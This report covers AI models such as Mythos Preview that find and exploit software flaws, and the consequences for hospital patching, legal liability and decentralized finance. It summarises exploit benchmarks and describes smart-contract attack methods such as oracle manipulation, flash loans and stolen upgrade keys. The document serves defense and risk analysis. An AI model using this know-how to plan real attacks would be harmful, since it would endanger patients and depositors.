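Clearwater's briefing defines a more useful date for hospitals to worry about. Its "Frontier AI Model Day" is the day when the groups that attack American health care get AI with this level of skill and begin using it. That could happen months after a capable Chinese model exists, or sooner if criminals start with a weaker one. Clearwater sells security services to healthcare organizations and has a reason to overstate the urgency, but its definition does distinguish between having a tool and using it.

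### Faster patching in a building that never closes

The most direct advice to hospitals came from Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, who says in the group's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes* that security teams will need to patch faster and plan for taking devices offline to do it. A hospital can't restart a monitor while a patient is attached to it, so it has to decide in advance when each device can be spared and what staff will use instead.

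Several large American health systems said they were already preparing to install software updates faster. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia said the system was arranging "same-day patching windows" with its operations staff. Robert Eardley, the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, expected that software may change every night. Hospitals normally test an update before installing it, in case it breaks something that doctors depend on, and Eardley thought nightly changes would force them to automate the testing. Brent Lamm of UNC Health in North Carolina had begun warning clinical teams that maintenance might come at shorter notice.

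These are plans, and none of the executives reported how quickly their hospitals patch. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida gives reasons to expect delays. Clinical systems have to stay available, so hospitals upgrade electronic health records and similar software less often than other organizations upgrade theirs. Buying new security tools also takes longer, partly because hospitals need privacy contracts with suppliers who handle patient data. Medical devices are even harder to update, since a hospital often can't change their software without the manufacturer.

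A same-day window helps only once a patch exists, and for most hospital software only the supplier can write one. Lamm was therefore working with vendors that were preparing updates based on their own use of the new AI models. In late May, Anthropic made this easier by letting Glasswing members share what they had learned with outsiders, and on June 2 it opened the program to about 150 more organizations, some of them in health care, as Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026) reports.

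As more flaws are found, hospitals also have more to sort through. By August, Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) reported that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering how to revise the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalog of known flaws, as reports of new ones poured in. A hospital that tries to install every patch on the day it arrives could spend much of its effort on flaws that no attacker would bother to exploit.

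In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, chief security officer Errol Weiss attributes the hurry to two fears. He says security chiefs worry that attacks which once took months or days to prepare will take "hours and minutes", and that many hospitals in a region could lose their systems at once. Anthropic's experiments with FreeBSD and Linux reasonably support hours, but not minutes. The fear of simultaneous outages is easier to justify, because hospitals buy the same software from the same suppliers, so one exploit could work on many of them.

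How many hospitals can follow this advice may depend on money. Weiss usually names a lack of resources as the biggest problem for hospital security chiefs, and Edathumparampil points out that many health systems have thin or negative margins. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that most hospital networks couldn't act quickly on a model's findings even if they had access to the model, because they can't afford the staff and patching systems. The executives who spoke to Becker's mostly run large organizations, and a small rural hospital would probably find same-day patching much harder.

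### Limiting what an attacker can do with a flaw

Jason Elrod, the security chief of MultiCare Health System, assumes that many flaws will remain. "I cannot make all my vulnerable systems invulnerable," he says in Digital Health Insights' *What could Claude Mythos mean for healthcare cyber risks?* (2026). The alternative is to manage how exploitable they are by giving attackers fewer systems to reach, keeping tighter control over those they can still reach, and limiting the "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads once someone gets in.

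Suppose a hospital's scanner has a security flaw and the manufacturer no longer updates its software. The hospital can make the flaw much less useful to an attacker by putting the scanner on a separate section of the network, where it can exchange data only with the server that stores its images. An intruder who takes over a reception computer then can't reach the scanner directly, and one who takes over the scanner can't use it to open patient records.

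Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health recommends this kind of segmentation for the same reason: some old hospital platforms will never get another patch. Anderson similarly advised replacing old systems where possible and putting controls around the others. Joy Oh of Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati wants to run fewer applications, which would also leave fewer to patch.

Anthropic's results give this approach some support, since Linux's layered defenses stopped Mythos Preview from attacking it over a network. FreeBSD's standard defense did not stop it, and a firewall between two parts of a hospital network can also have gaps, so hospitals should check such layers before relying on them. Without a test against a well-defended network, nobody outside Anthropic could tell hospitals how much segmentation would slow the model down.

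Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health in Michigan, goes further and plans for attacks that succeed. He expects models like Mythos Preview to become widely available, and thinks they make existing attacks faster and easier without creating entirely new risks. Corewell therefore aims to "withstand and recover". The 2024 attack on Ascension, a large hospital operator, shows how hard recovery can be. The attackers encrypted its servers and compromised its backups, according to Health-ISAC's summary of the incident. Ascension had to divert patients, cancel procedures and delay tests. To recover from a similar attack, a hospital needs backups that an intruder on its main network can't alter, and it has to practice restoring from them.

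### Change Healthcare and the missing login check

The most disruptive recent attack on American health care did not need a model like Mythos Preview. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that processes insurance claims and payments for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the country. They got in through a system that lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), Digital Health Insights notes. MFA, an old and fairly cheap safeguard, asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in.

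A Mythos-class model would have made little difference to how those attackers got in, though it might have helped them move through the network and take over more computers afterward. Faster patching would also have made little difference to how they got in, because software updates don't fix a missing login check. MFA stops people who log in with someone else's password, but it doesn't stop an exploit that skips the login, as the FreeBSD one did. If such exploits become easy to produce, hospitals will need both MFA and quick patching, but a hospital with no MFA should still start with MFA.

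The American Hospital Association (AHA) ranked the risks in a similar order. AHA's *Health Care Cybersecurity Considerations* (2026), published three days after the Health-ISAC bulletin, puts attacks by autonomous AI third, behind geopolitical tensions and attacks on suppliers. According to FBI figures that AHA cites, the healthcare sector suffered 460 ransomware attacks in 2025, more than any other critical sector and all before Mythos Preview. AHA also counts 574 million people affected by hacking incidents since 2020, which must include many people more than once because it far exceeds the US population.

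Later in the year, attackers still appeared to find the old methods worthwhile. In September, *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector* (Jones, 2026) reported that hackers had been phoning healthcare workers and tricking them into giving up their login details. In October, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (ASPR, 2026), a post from the US health department's preparedness office, discussed advanced AI at length but concluded that "the fundamentals still matter most". Its list of fundamentals starts with MFA, an equipment inventory, timely patching and an incident response plan.

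Hospitals can turn on MFA for their own staff but not at suppliers like Change Healthcare, where much of the damage happens. AHA's *2025 Cybersecurity Year in Review, Part Two* (2025) says that over 80% of stolen patient records came from vendors, health plans and other organizations that aren't hospitals. The figure counts records, so one enormous breach weighs more than hundreds of small ones, and it doesn't measure how often hospitals themselves lose their systems. Still, a hospital that installed every patch the day it came out in 2024 could have been unable to process its claims when Change Healthcare went down. After that attack, Health-ISAC advised the sector to identify suppliers that too many organizations depended on and to hold exercises that would expose single points of failure. Mythos Preview makes that advice more urgent, since an attacker would get the most from a new exploit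 by using it on a supplier with thousands of hospital customers.

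## What did lawyers say the law already requires?

If a hospital leaves a flaw unfixed and is attacked, regulators may investigate and patients may sue. In the weeks after Anthropic's announcement, American law firms told clients that the law already required them to prepare for attackers with AI as capable as Mythos Preview. Epstein Becker Green made this argument on May 1 in National Law Review's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* (2026).

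American laws that protect personal data generally require organizations to take reasonable steps against threats they can anticipate. The firm's examples include the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patient records, and New York's SHIELD Act, which covers businesses that hold New Yorkers' private information. The lawyers argue that effective AI-powered attacks "are no longer emerging; they have arrived", so organizations should include them in their risk assessments.

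The lawyers' main evidence is an earlier campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which attackers used AI against technology companies, financial institutions, manufacturers and government agencies. They call it "fully automated", although Epstein Becker Green, in a companion piece, puts the AI's share at 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They also cite 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, but don't separate hacking from ordinary fraud. Even so, by May a large hospital or bank would have struggled to claim that an AI-assisted attack was unforeseeable.

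The lawyers recommend seven steps:

1. Keep a written security program that covers AI-related threats and follows recognized frameworks.
2. Check whether biometric and other login systems could withstand AI-generated impersonation.
3. Fund AI tools that find flaws and respond to attacks, especially for older systems that hold patient data.
4. Revise incident response plans for attacks that AI carries out by itself.
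5. Train staff to recognize AI-assisted impersonation and email fraud.
6. Hire security professionals who can manage the defenses and document them.
7. Review supplier contracts for terms on AI security, breach notification and who pays for losses.

The lawyers don't include faster patching among the seven. Elsewhere in the article, they write only that the current speed and cadence of patching "may represent a gap in the age of AI". This caution is appropriate, since a duty to consider a threat doesn't determine how quickly an organization must fix each flaw. A hospital could take AI-assisted attacks seriously and decide to isolate an old server instead of rushing to update it.

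Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, came closer to recommending continuous remediation. In an April alert, it said companies "may be at a disadvantage" if they treat vulnerability management as "a periodic checklist" rather than "a continuous, instrumented process", but it didn't say they were breaking the law. Law firms earn fees from the reviews and contract changes they recommend, so clients have reason to check the alerts against the actual rules.

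### How a HIPAA risk analysis works

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to assess the risks to their electronic patient data and reduce them to "a reasonable and appropriate level". According to risk analysis guidance from HHS, the US health department, a hospital first finds out where it stores, receives and sends patient data, including through suppliers. It then lists the threats and vulnerabilities, checks which safeguards are already working, and estimates how likely each threat is to exploit each vulnerability and how much harm would follow. It uses these two estimates to assign risk levels, and writes down what it will do about each.

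HHS mentions averaging the likelihood and impact estimates as one possible way to rate risk. Suppose a hospital scores both from 1 to 5. It gives a flaw in an old server a 2 for likelihood, because writing an exploit takes rare skill, and a 4 for impact, so the risk is 3. If the hospital then learns how readily Mythos Preview wrote exploits for known Linux flaws and raises the likelihood to 4, the risk becomes 4 and the flaw moves up the repair list, although neither the server nor the law has changed. Epstein Becker Green recommends this kind of revision in its companion piece, saying that hospitals "should consider accounting for AI-augmented vulnerability exploitation" in their HIPAA analyses.

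The rule sets no schedule for any of this. HHS says the analysis should be ongoing but accepts that some organizations update it yearly, or even every three years, depending on their circumstances. The rule also gives no deadline for patching. In a January 2026 newsletter, HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, told hospitals to apply patches "or take other remedial actions as appropriate" and said patching "is not a one-time event". *HIPAA Update*, a legal bulletin, described this as a mandatory duty to treat patching as "a continuous process, not an episodic task", though the newsletter carries a notice that it does not legally bind anyone outside the federal government.

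HHS's proposed revision of the Security Rule would give hospitals 15 days to patch critical vulnerabilities and 30 days to patch high-severity ones, according to *HIPAA Security Rule 2026 Changes*. But in the summer of 2026, HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The existing rule stays in force meanwhile, and the law firm Clark Hill notes that recent enforcement has covered how organizations respond to known vulnerabilities.

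In an investigation, OCR wants proof that a hospital followed its own policies. Mintz (2026) lists the evidence OCR looks for, including repair plans with timeframes, management approvals, meeting notes and system logs. OCR has penalized slow patching before. In a 2014 settlement with a mental-health provider in Anchorage, it blamed a breach partly on the provider's failure to install available patches regularly.

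### When a late patch is negligent

Patients generally sue under state law, often for negligence. Kitchen, Coogan and Christian, lawyers at Jones Day, reviewed such cases in *The Evolution of Legal Risks Pertaining to Patch Management and Vulnerability Management* (2021). A negligence plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Data-breach claims often fail because courts in several states have found no general duty to protect personal information.

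Where a duty exists, courts have seldom said exactly what it requires. Kitchen and colleagues found that three kinds of evidence have mattered. The first is whether the defendant followed industry standards, such as the payment-card industry's, which then required companies to install critical patches within a month of release. The second is whether the defendant followed its own policies. Doing so helped a student-loan company win its case. The third is what the defendant knew. Innovak, which made software for school districts, failed to get a lawsuit dismissed after the plaintiffs alleged that it had known of the relevant flaw since 2014.

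Some standards already used the word "continuous". In 2016, California's attorney general treated the Center for Internet Security's controls as the minimum for reasonable security, and by 2021 one of them was called "Continuous Vulnerability Management". It calls for automated scanning and patching tools, repeated scans and a way to rank risks, but not for installing every patch immediately. The attorney general was worried about much longer delays. In California's breaches from 2012 to 2015, attackers had mostly exploited flaws more than a year after a fix became public.

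### A hospital that waits three weeks

Suppose a supplier releases a patch on June 1 for the server that stores a hospital's scans, and the hospital's software reports the flaw the next day. The hospital must take the server offline to install the patch, so it schedules the work for its June 22 maintenance window. On June 12, attackers exploit the flaw and copy patient records.

OCR would ask what the hospital did in the ten days after it learned of the flaw. If staff rated the risk, isolated the server, recorded why they were waiting and got a manager's approval, the hospital could argue that it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level even though the attack succeeded. An entry in the maintenance calendar would be much weaker evidence.

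Patients suing for negligence could easily show that the hospital knew about the flaw. They would have a stronger case if the hospital's own policy set a one-week deadline for fixing critical flaws. The hospital could reply that it planned to patch within the month allowed by the payment-card industry's standard, although that standard wasn't written for patient records. The patients would also have to show that the patch would have prevented the theft. A patch wouldn't have stopped attackers who logged in with a stolen password, as they did at Change Healthcare.

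Whether three weeks was too long depends partly on what a faster repair would have cost. A federal appeals court described a similar test in 2015, when it ruled on the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) lawsuit against the hotel company Wyndham over its security. The test compares the probability and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of stronger security. It comes from consumer-protection law, and a court hearing a negligence case need not use it, but it shows how AI could change whether a repair counts as too slow.

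In a hypothetical example, a theft would cause $20 million in harm, and an emergency shutdown would cause $100,000 in harm by delaying care. If the chance of an attack during the three weeks is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from waiting is $20,000, and waiting is reasonable. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 50, the expected harm is $400,000, and the hospital should shut the server down and patch it. If the hospital can instead isolate the server for $5,000 and cut the remaining risk by 90%, the expected harm falls to $40,000, and waiting for the window is reasonable again.

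The likelihood would be the hardest of these numbers to defend in court. Lawyers for the patients could cite the spring's warnings, including law firms' alerts, as proof that the hospital should have expected exploits sooner. The hospital could answer that the warnings mostly described tests of a model that very few people could use.

### Contracts that promise "reasonable" patching

A supplier's delay in patching can harm a hospital that patched its own computers promptly. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the NotPetya malware exploited three months later. Princeton Community Hospital said that it had installed the patch but that its speech-recognition supplier, Nuance, had not. The malware allegedly entered through Nuance's privileged access to the hospital's network and caused nearly $11 million in damage. A court let the hospital's lawsuit proceed, and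 the two sides later agreed to end it. Another hospital system, Heritage Valley, lost a similar case because the court found that Nuance owed it nothing beyond what their contract required.

The wording of a contract can therefore decide who pays. Fisher Phillips' *6 Cybersecurity Steps You Should Take After Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* warns that a supplier's promise of "reasonable" patching "may not be enforceable" when AI tools can exploit flaws within hours. The firm cites no case, and the warning is probably too strong, since courts often interpret "reasonable". The customer's difficulty would be proving that the supplier broke the promise. A hospital whose supplier took three weeks to patch a flaw would have to persuade a court that three weeks was unreasonable, while the supplier could point to competitors that took just as long.

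A contract that sets a number of days to fix critical flaws would leave less to argue about. It could also require a supplier that misses the deadline to disconnect from the hospital's network, which might have spared Princeton most of the damage. Small hospitals may struggle to get such terms from a large vendor.

### Weeks or minutes?

The law firm Skadden made the boldest claim about timing. In the part of a June memo about Europe and the UK, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) wrote that patch cycles lasting weeks instead of minutes were "unlikely to satisfy these recalibrated expectations". This is a prediction about what regulators, customers and business partners will expect, and a company that patches in weeks is not necessarily breaking any law.

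In April, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden had written more cautiously, in *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity*, that such cycles "may no longer be sufficient" against attackers with AI. The June memo, which carries an advertising label, cites no ruling or regulation to justify its stronger wording. The European laws it describes require manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay" and companies to take "appropriate" measures. Their 24- and 72-hour limits apply to reporting incidents to the authorities.

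American authorities that have specified a deadline have also allowed weeks. In a 2020 settlement, the FTC gave the video-meeting company Zoom 30 days to fix serious flaws after detecting them. The delayed HIPAA revision would allow 15 days at its strictest, and the grid's patching rule allows even longer. Patching within minutes would also be impossible for the many flaws that have no patch yet. By May 22, according to Skadden's own memo, Anthropic could confirm fixes for only 97 of the estimated 6,202 serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software, partly because Anthropic was disclosing them slowly.

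The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) moved partway toward Skadden's position on May 21. DFS regulates banks, insurers and licensed cryptocurrency businesses, among others. It told these companies to review their timelines and decide whether "accelerated detection and remediation processes are necessary", according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). It did not specify a number of days. Its regulation already required companies to fix vulnerabilities in a "timely" way, starting with the riskiest, and DFS said it was not adding new requirements.

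Companies still have reason to take the letter seriously, because DFS has cited earlier letters like it in enforcement settlements. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* advises companies to record why they adopted or declined each measure. A bank that keeps its monthly patching schedule may therefore have to explain why a month is still fast enough. The letter doesn't apply to hospitals or power companies, though their lawyers can expect opponents to quote it.

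A ruling on a breach from 2026 could take years. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, OCR announced a settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network over a ransomware attack from February 2023. A week later, four states settled with the medical-transcription company Perry Johnson over a breach from March 2023. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company had no multi-factor authentication and that its poorly configured monitoring software failed to alert anyone. Both settlements came about three years and eight months after the breach. At that pace, a hospital attacked in the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would settle around the end of 2029.

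### The legal risks of moving faster

An organization that scans its systems with AI may find hundreds of flaws at once and be unable to fix most of them soon. If attackers exploit one of the unfixed flaws, the dated list of findings could help patients prove what the organization knew. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to document when they learned of a flaw, what they did and why, and to involve lawyers in handling the findings. Attorney-client privilege can keep requests for legal advice out of court, but it generally doesn't hide the fact that a scan found a flaw on a particular day.

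HIPAA requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of risks, and OCR's newsletter lists vulnerability scans among the ways to identify flaws, so a hospital can't solve this problem by refusing to look for them. It is safer if it scans with a plan for the results and keeps a record of which flaws it fixed first and how it protected the systems that had to wait.

Automated repair creates a different danger. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* describes a hypothetical AI tool that correctly finds a flaw but installs a patch that disables medical devices or industrial equipment. The victims might blame the hospital, the maker of the AI tool, the maker of the device or an outside security contractor, and the essay calls liability in such a case "largely undefined". This somewhat overstates the uncertainty. A court could still ask whether the hospital tested the patch, limited what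 the tool could change and kept a way to undo the changes, but it would have less guidance on dividing the blame among the companies that supplied the tool and the device.

Companies may also face claims for automating too little. Skadden expects plaintiffs to cite the availability of defensive AI as evidence of what counts as reasonable security. In California, consumers can seek $100 to $750 each when a company's poor security exposes certain unencrypted personal data, so a breach affecting 100,000 people could cost $10 million to $75 million.

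The DFS letter asked companies to consider faster repairs, but it also suggested extra testing and human oversight before they put AI-written code into use. A hospital could follow both pieces of advice by letting a tool patch office laptops automatically while requiring a person to test and approve any change to equipment that patients depend on.

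## How could AI bug-finding threaten decentralized finance?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) services run on smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and move funds according to rules in their code. These programs are stored on a blockchain, a transaction record shared by many computers. If the rules contain a mistake, anyone who finds it may be able to take other people's deposits directly. An attacker who breaks into a hospital needs another step to make money, usually demanding a ransom or selling records.

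*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from 2023. The contract behind a token called SafeMoon had a function for destroying tokens that didn't check whether the person using it owned them. An attacker could destroy tokens in a trading pool, raising the price of the rest, and then sell at a profit. The theft brought in $8.6 million.

A contract's code is usually public, so attackers can read it. Of the 541 real thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, 79% involved contracts with published source code, and the rest exposed at least their machine code. An attacker can also copy the whole blockchain to a private computer and rehearse the theft against real balances. On the live blockchain, a transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so a failed attempt may cost little more than a fee. This rule also makes "flash loans" possible. A contract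 can lend a stranger millions of dollars without collateral, because the loan is undone unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that companies can often contain or reverse the damage from ordinary software bugs, but losses from smart contract bugs are often instant and irreversible.

### What surrounds a contract

A contract also depends on systems outside its own code, and an attacker gains something different from each:

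- Signing keys are secret numbers that authorize transactions. A user's key gives a thief that user's funds, but an administrator's key may let the thief rewrite the contract's rules and empty it.
- Bridges let people use assets from one blockchain on another, typically by locking up the original and issuing a substitute. An attacker who can forge a bridge's messages can release the locked assets or create substitutes with nothing behind them.
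- Price oracles tell contracts what assets are worth. Suppose a contract lends up to 80% of the value of a borrower's collateral. An attacker who makes the oracle report $10 for a $1 token can deposit a million tokens, borrow $8 million and abandon collateral worth $1 million.
- Websites are how most people reach a contract. An attacker who alters one can display an ordinary payment while asking the user's wallet to approve a transfer to the attacker.

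Losses spread because DeFi services accept one another's tokens. A lender with sound code can still lose money if it accepts substitute tokens from a broken bridge as collateral. After the theft involving the KelpDAO service in April 2026, OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, found that the contracts had worked as written and that the failure was apparently in the setup around a bridge.

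### Two widely quoted success rates

To judge what Mythos Preview could do to DeFi, commentators mostly relied on tests of earlier models. One was SCONE-bench, from a December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, whose work Anthropic supported through a fellowship program. They built it from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent received a contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and a million coins, and had an hour to find a flaw and write an exploit. It succeeded if it gained at least 0.1 coin, worth a few hundred dollars at most.

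Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Some of those thefts were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues also did a separate count of only the thefts that happened after that data ended. On these, they report that success rose from 2% to 55.88% within a year.

The second figure pools three models that together exploited 19 contracts, so there must have been 34 in all. One contract in 34 is 2.9%, so the 2% was probably a single success. The improvement was still large. The best individual model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 most recent contracts. The dollar total is a less reliable guide because two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million in simulated theft.

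OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released the other test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It used 120 flaws from 40 audits and had separate tasks for finding, fixing and exploiting them. In the exploit task, an agent had to drain funds from contracts on a test blockchain, and the grader replayed its transactions to check the result. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports top scores of 45.6% for finding flaws, 41.5% for fixing them and 72% for exploiting them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0%.

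The 72% is a score on a selected subset of the 120 flaws, according to Peng and colleagues, so it doesn't mean that an AI exploited 72% of all of them. In their rerun, the subset contained 24 flaws, and an agent got partial credit for taking part of the money.

OpenZeppelin (2026) found other problems with EVMbench. The models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training, and at least four flaws that the benchmark rated as severe can't be exploited. One supposedly lets a trader collect two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects any cancellation of an order without an owner.

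### Known flaws and new ones

Both tests gave agents only contracts that had a flaw. Peng and colleagues tried to get closer to real conditions by testing models on 22 thefts that took place after all the models had come out. The best model identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Five models then tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per attempt, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

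This looks inconsistent with the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose agents reproduced more than half of the thefts that were too recent to be in their training data, but the setups differed. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a million coins and counted the best of eight attempts, while the agents in the later test had to assemble the tokens they needed. Many of them couldn't combine loans, approvals and trades into one working sequence. One of the three researchers behind the later test works at BlockSec, which sells contract audits and has reason to show that AI can't replace auditors. But the result may also reflect the models tested, which were older than Mythos Preview.

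Newer models did better with some help. In June 2026, Huang and colleagues told agents which function was faulty and what kind of mistake it contained, and let them test their exploits as they worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 43.7%, measured as a share of what the original thieves had taken. Without those hints, the same model identified the flaw in 37.5% of cases. Memory of older thefts probably helped, since Claude Opus 4.7 identified 36.3% of flaws from thefts before 2025 but only 20.9% from later ones.

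Mythos Preview has the highest published score on recent thefts. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. With eight attempts each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model. The sample is small, but the result makes the earlier zero out of 110 a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. Models have also improved since May. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in a web-browser engine. At least some of that skill probably carries over to contracts.

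None of these scores measures the chance of finding a flaw in a contract not already known to have one. Xiao and colleagues tested that separately in October 2025 by running two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two exploitable flaws.

One was in a function meant to calculate a user's rewards. The developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so each use credited the user with extra tokens. The other was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator hadn't named anyone to receive the trading fees, any stranger could name an address and collect them. Together the two exploits were worth $3,694. Two in 2,849 is about 0.07%, far below 55%, though nobody knows how many of the other contracts had flaws that the models missed.

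### When a search pays

For an attacker, a search is worth running when

p × V > C

where p is the probability of ending up with a working exploit, V is the money the attacker could take with it, and C is the cost of the search.

GPT-5's run on the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploits, which had to yield more than $1,738 each on average to cover that cost. They averaged $1,847, for a total profit of $218. The profit was small, but the researchers had made little effort to exclude unpromising contracts, which could have lowered the cost.

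Cheaper searches make smaller contracts worth searching. In a hypothetical case, each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance (p) of finding a working exploit. If a search costs $100, the attacker needs contracts that yield more than $100,000 each. At $1 per search, that threshold drops to $1,000, so a contract holding $5,000 becomes worth searching. A better model may also raise p. If p rises to 1 in 200 and a search still costs $1, the threshold drops to $200.

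The calculation leaves out competition. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money in the rewards contract, an anonymous outsider rescued it and returned it to its owners. A thief independently found the fee flaw four days after the AI did and took about $1,000. At least some people were already looking for flaws in very small contracts.

Defenders can run the same search, but whoever finds a flaw may earn much less by reporting it than by exploiting it. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculate that when 1 contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, attackers break even if an exploit is worth $6,000, while defenders need one worth $60,000. This tenfold gap would arise if the reward for reporting a flaw were a tenth of what a thief could steal.

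A contract's own developers have more reason to search for bugs than a bounty hunter does, because they and their users stand to lose the full amount. They also have only one contract to search, and they can do it before launch, when the contract holds no money and nobody is racing them to find a bug. For most projects, repeated searches would clearly be worth the few hundred dollars they cost.

It wouldn't make them safe, however, because the developers need to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. They also have to search again whenever a better model appears. OpenAI noticed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stop after finding the first. In May, OpenZeppelin's co-founder Manuel Aráoz cited this imbalance in calling "all of DeFi" unsafe, according to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026). His claim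 is too sweeping for a simple contract that has survived years of attacks, but it is a reasonable worry about new and complicated ones.

### How the industry responded

For an April 25 report, the news site CoinDesk asked DeFi executives what Mythos Preview had changed. Paul Vijender, head of security at the risk-management company Gauntlet, said "the bigger risks sit in infrastructure", according to Yellow's *Anthropic's Mythos Pushes DeFi To Rebuild Security After 12 April Hacks*. A fuller quotation in cryptonewz's *The Protocol* (2026) shows that he meant AI-assisted attacks on people as well as on systems.

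That month's two largest thefts supported this view, since they apparently didn't depend on bugs in contract code. But AI that finds bugs would help with only some attacks of this kind. Signing services and bridges run partly on ordinary servers, where Mythos Preview's skill at attacking Linux could be useful. Persuading an employee to approve a bad transaction takes a different skill, which the published tests of the model's hacking didn't measure.

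Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave Labs, which develops a large lending service, thought AI mostly intensified pressures that DeFi already faced. He told CoinDesk that the industry "is no stranger to well-funded and motivated adversaries". TodayOnChain's *How Anthropic’s Mythos model is forcing the crypto industry to rethink everything* contrasts his view with Vijender's call for continuous defense using AI, but the two are compatible. Kulechov's view is more convincing for Aave than for small projects, because a contract holding billions of dollars has always been worth an expert's time, whereas one holding $5,000 was protected partly by being too small to bother with.

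In *Can DeFi Survive Mythos?*, published in the crypto newsletter Bankless, Christopher (2026) worried more about depositors. Christopher expects the cost of finding flaws to collapse, and supports this with the misleading $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw. The $1.22 contract searches would have been better evidence, but the argument about risk doesn't depend on the $50 figure. Many people earn 2 to 4% a year in "vaults", where a manager spreads their money across DeFi services, and may think of them as savings accounts. Christopher cites an estimate by Luca Prosperi, founder of the crypto company M0, that lenders should receive 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than US government debt pays. Major markets on the lending service Morpho paid a fraction of that premium, even before accounting for the risk from better AI.

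Insurance covers little of what DeFi loses to hacks. Premiums of 2 to 5% a year can use up the whole yield, and Nexus Mutual, the oldest DeFi insurer, covers contract bugs and oracle failures but not phishing or stolen access. It has paid $18.6 million in claims since 2019. Christopher compared this with the $3.4 billion that crypto lost to hacks in 2025. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because $1.5 billion of that was stolen from Bybit, a conventional exchange rather than a DeFi service. Christopher still hoped that attack and defense would keep pace with each other if AI companies gave crypto's defenders early access to their models.

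Hypernative, which sells monitoring for blockchain services, told projects to assume that their code contains undiscovered flaws. But Hypernative's *From EVMbench to Mythos* (2026) also reports that the company had seen more attacks in which the exploit failed immediately and the attacker seemed to have relied on AI to write it. One attacker accidentally published the attack's source code. Hypernative calls such failures temporary, which is plausible given how quickly the test scores rose.

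Hypernative recommends the kind of software it sells, which detects an attack and responds within seconds, for example by pausing the contract. That may be too slow. Nearly all the thefts that Huang and colleagues collected took place within a single transaction, so the money is gone once that transaction goes through. The software has to block the transaction before then or recognize the preparations for an attack, such as a new, unfamiliar contract funded through an anonymizing service. Hypernative says it does both, but gives no figures for how many attacks it stops or how often it interrupts legitimate business.

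### Repairing a contract

Developers can't edit a smart contract once it is on the blockchain, so some split it into two parts to allow repairs. Users interact with a proxy, which keeps the same address, holds the funds and runs code from a second contract. To fix a flaw, the developers publish a corrected version of the second contract and use an upgrade key to sign a transaction that points the proxy to it.

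Only 153 of the 541 thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection involved a proxy. Without a proxy, developers generally have to launch a new contract and ask users to move their money, while the old contract remains open to attack.

A thief who steals the upgrade key doesn't need to find a flaw, because they can point the proxy to a contract that hands over all the funds. Many projects therefore use a multisig, which requires several people to sign each upgrade. That protects against the theft of one key, but not against someone who deceives enough of the signers, and it can slow an urgent repair if the signers are asleep.

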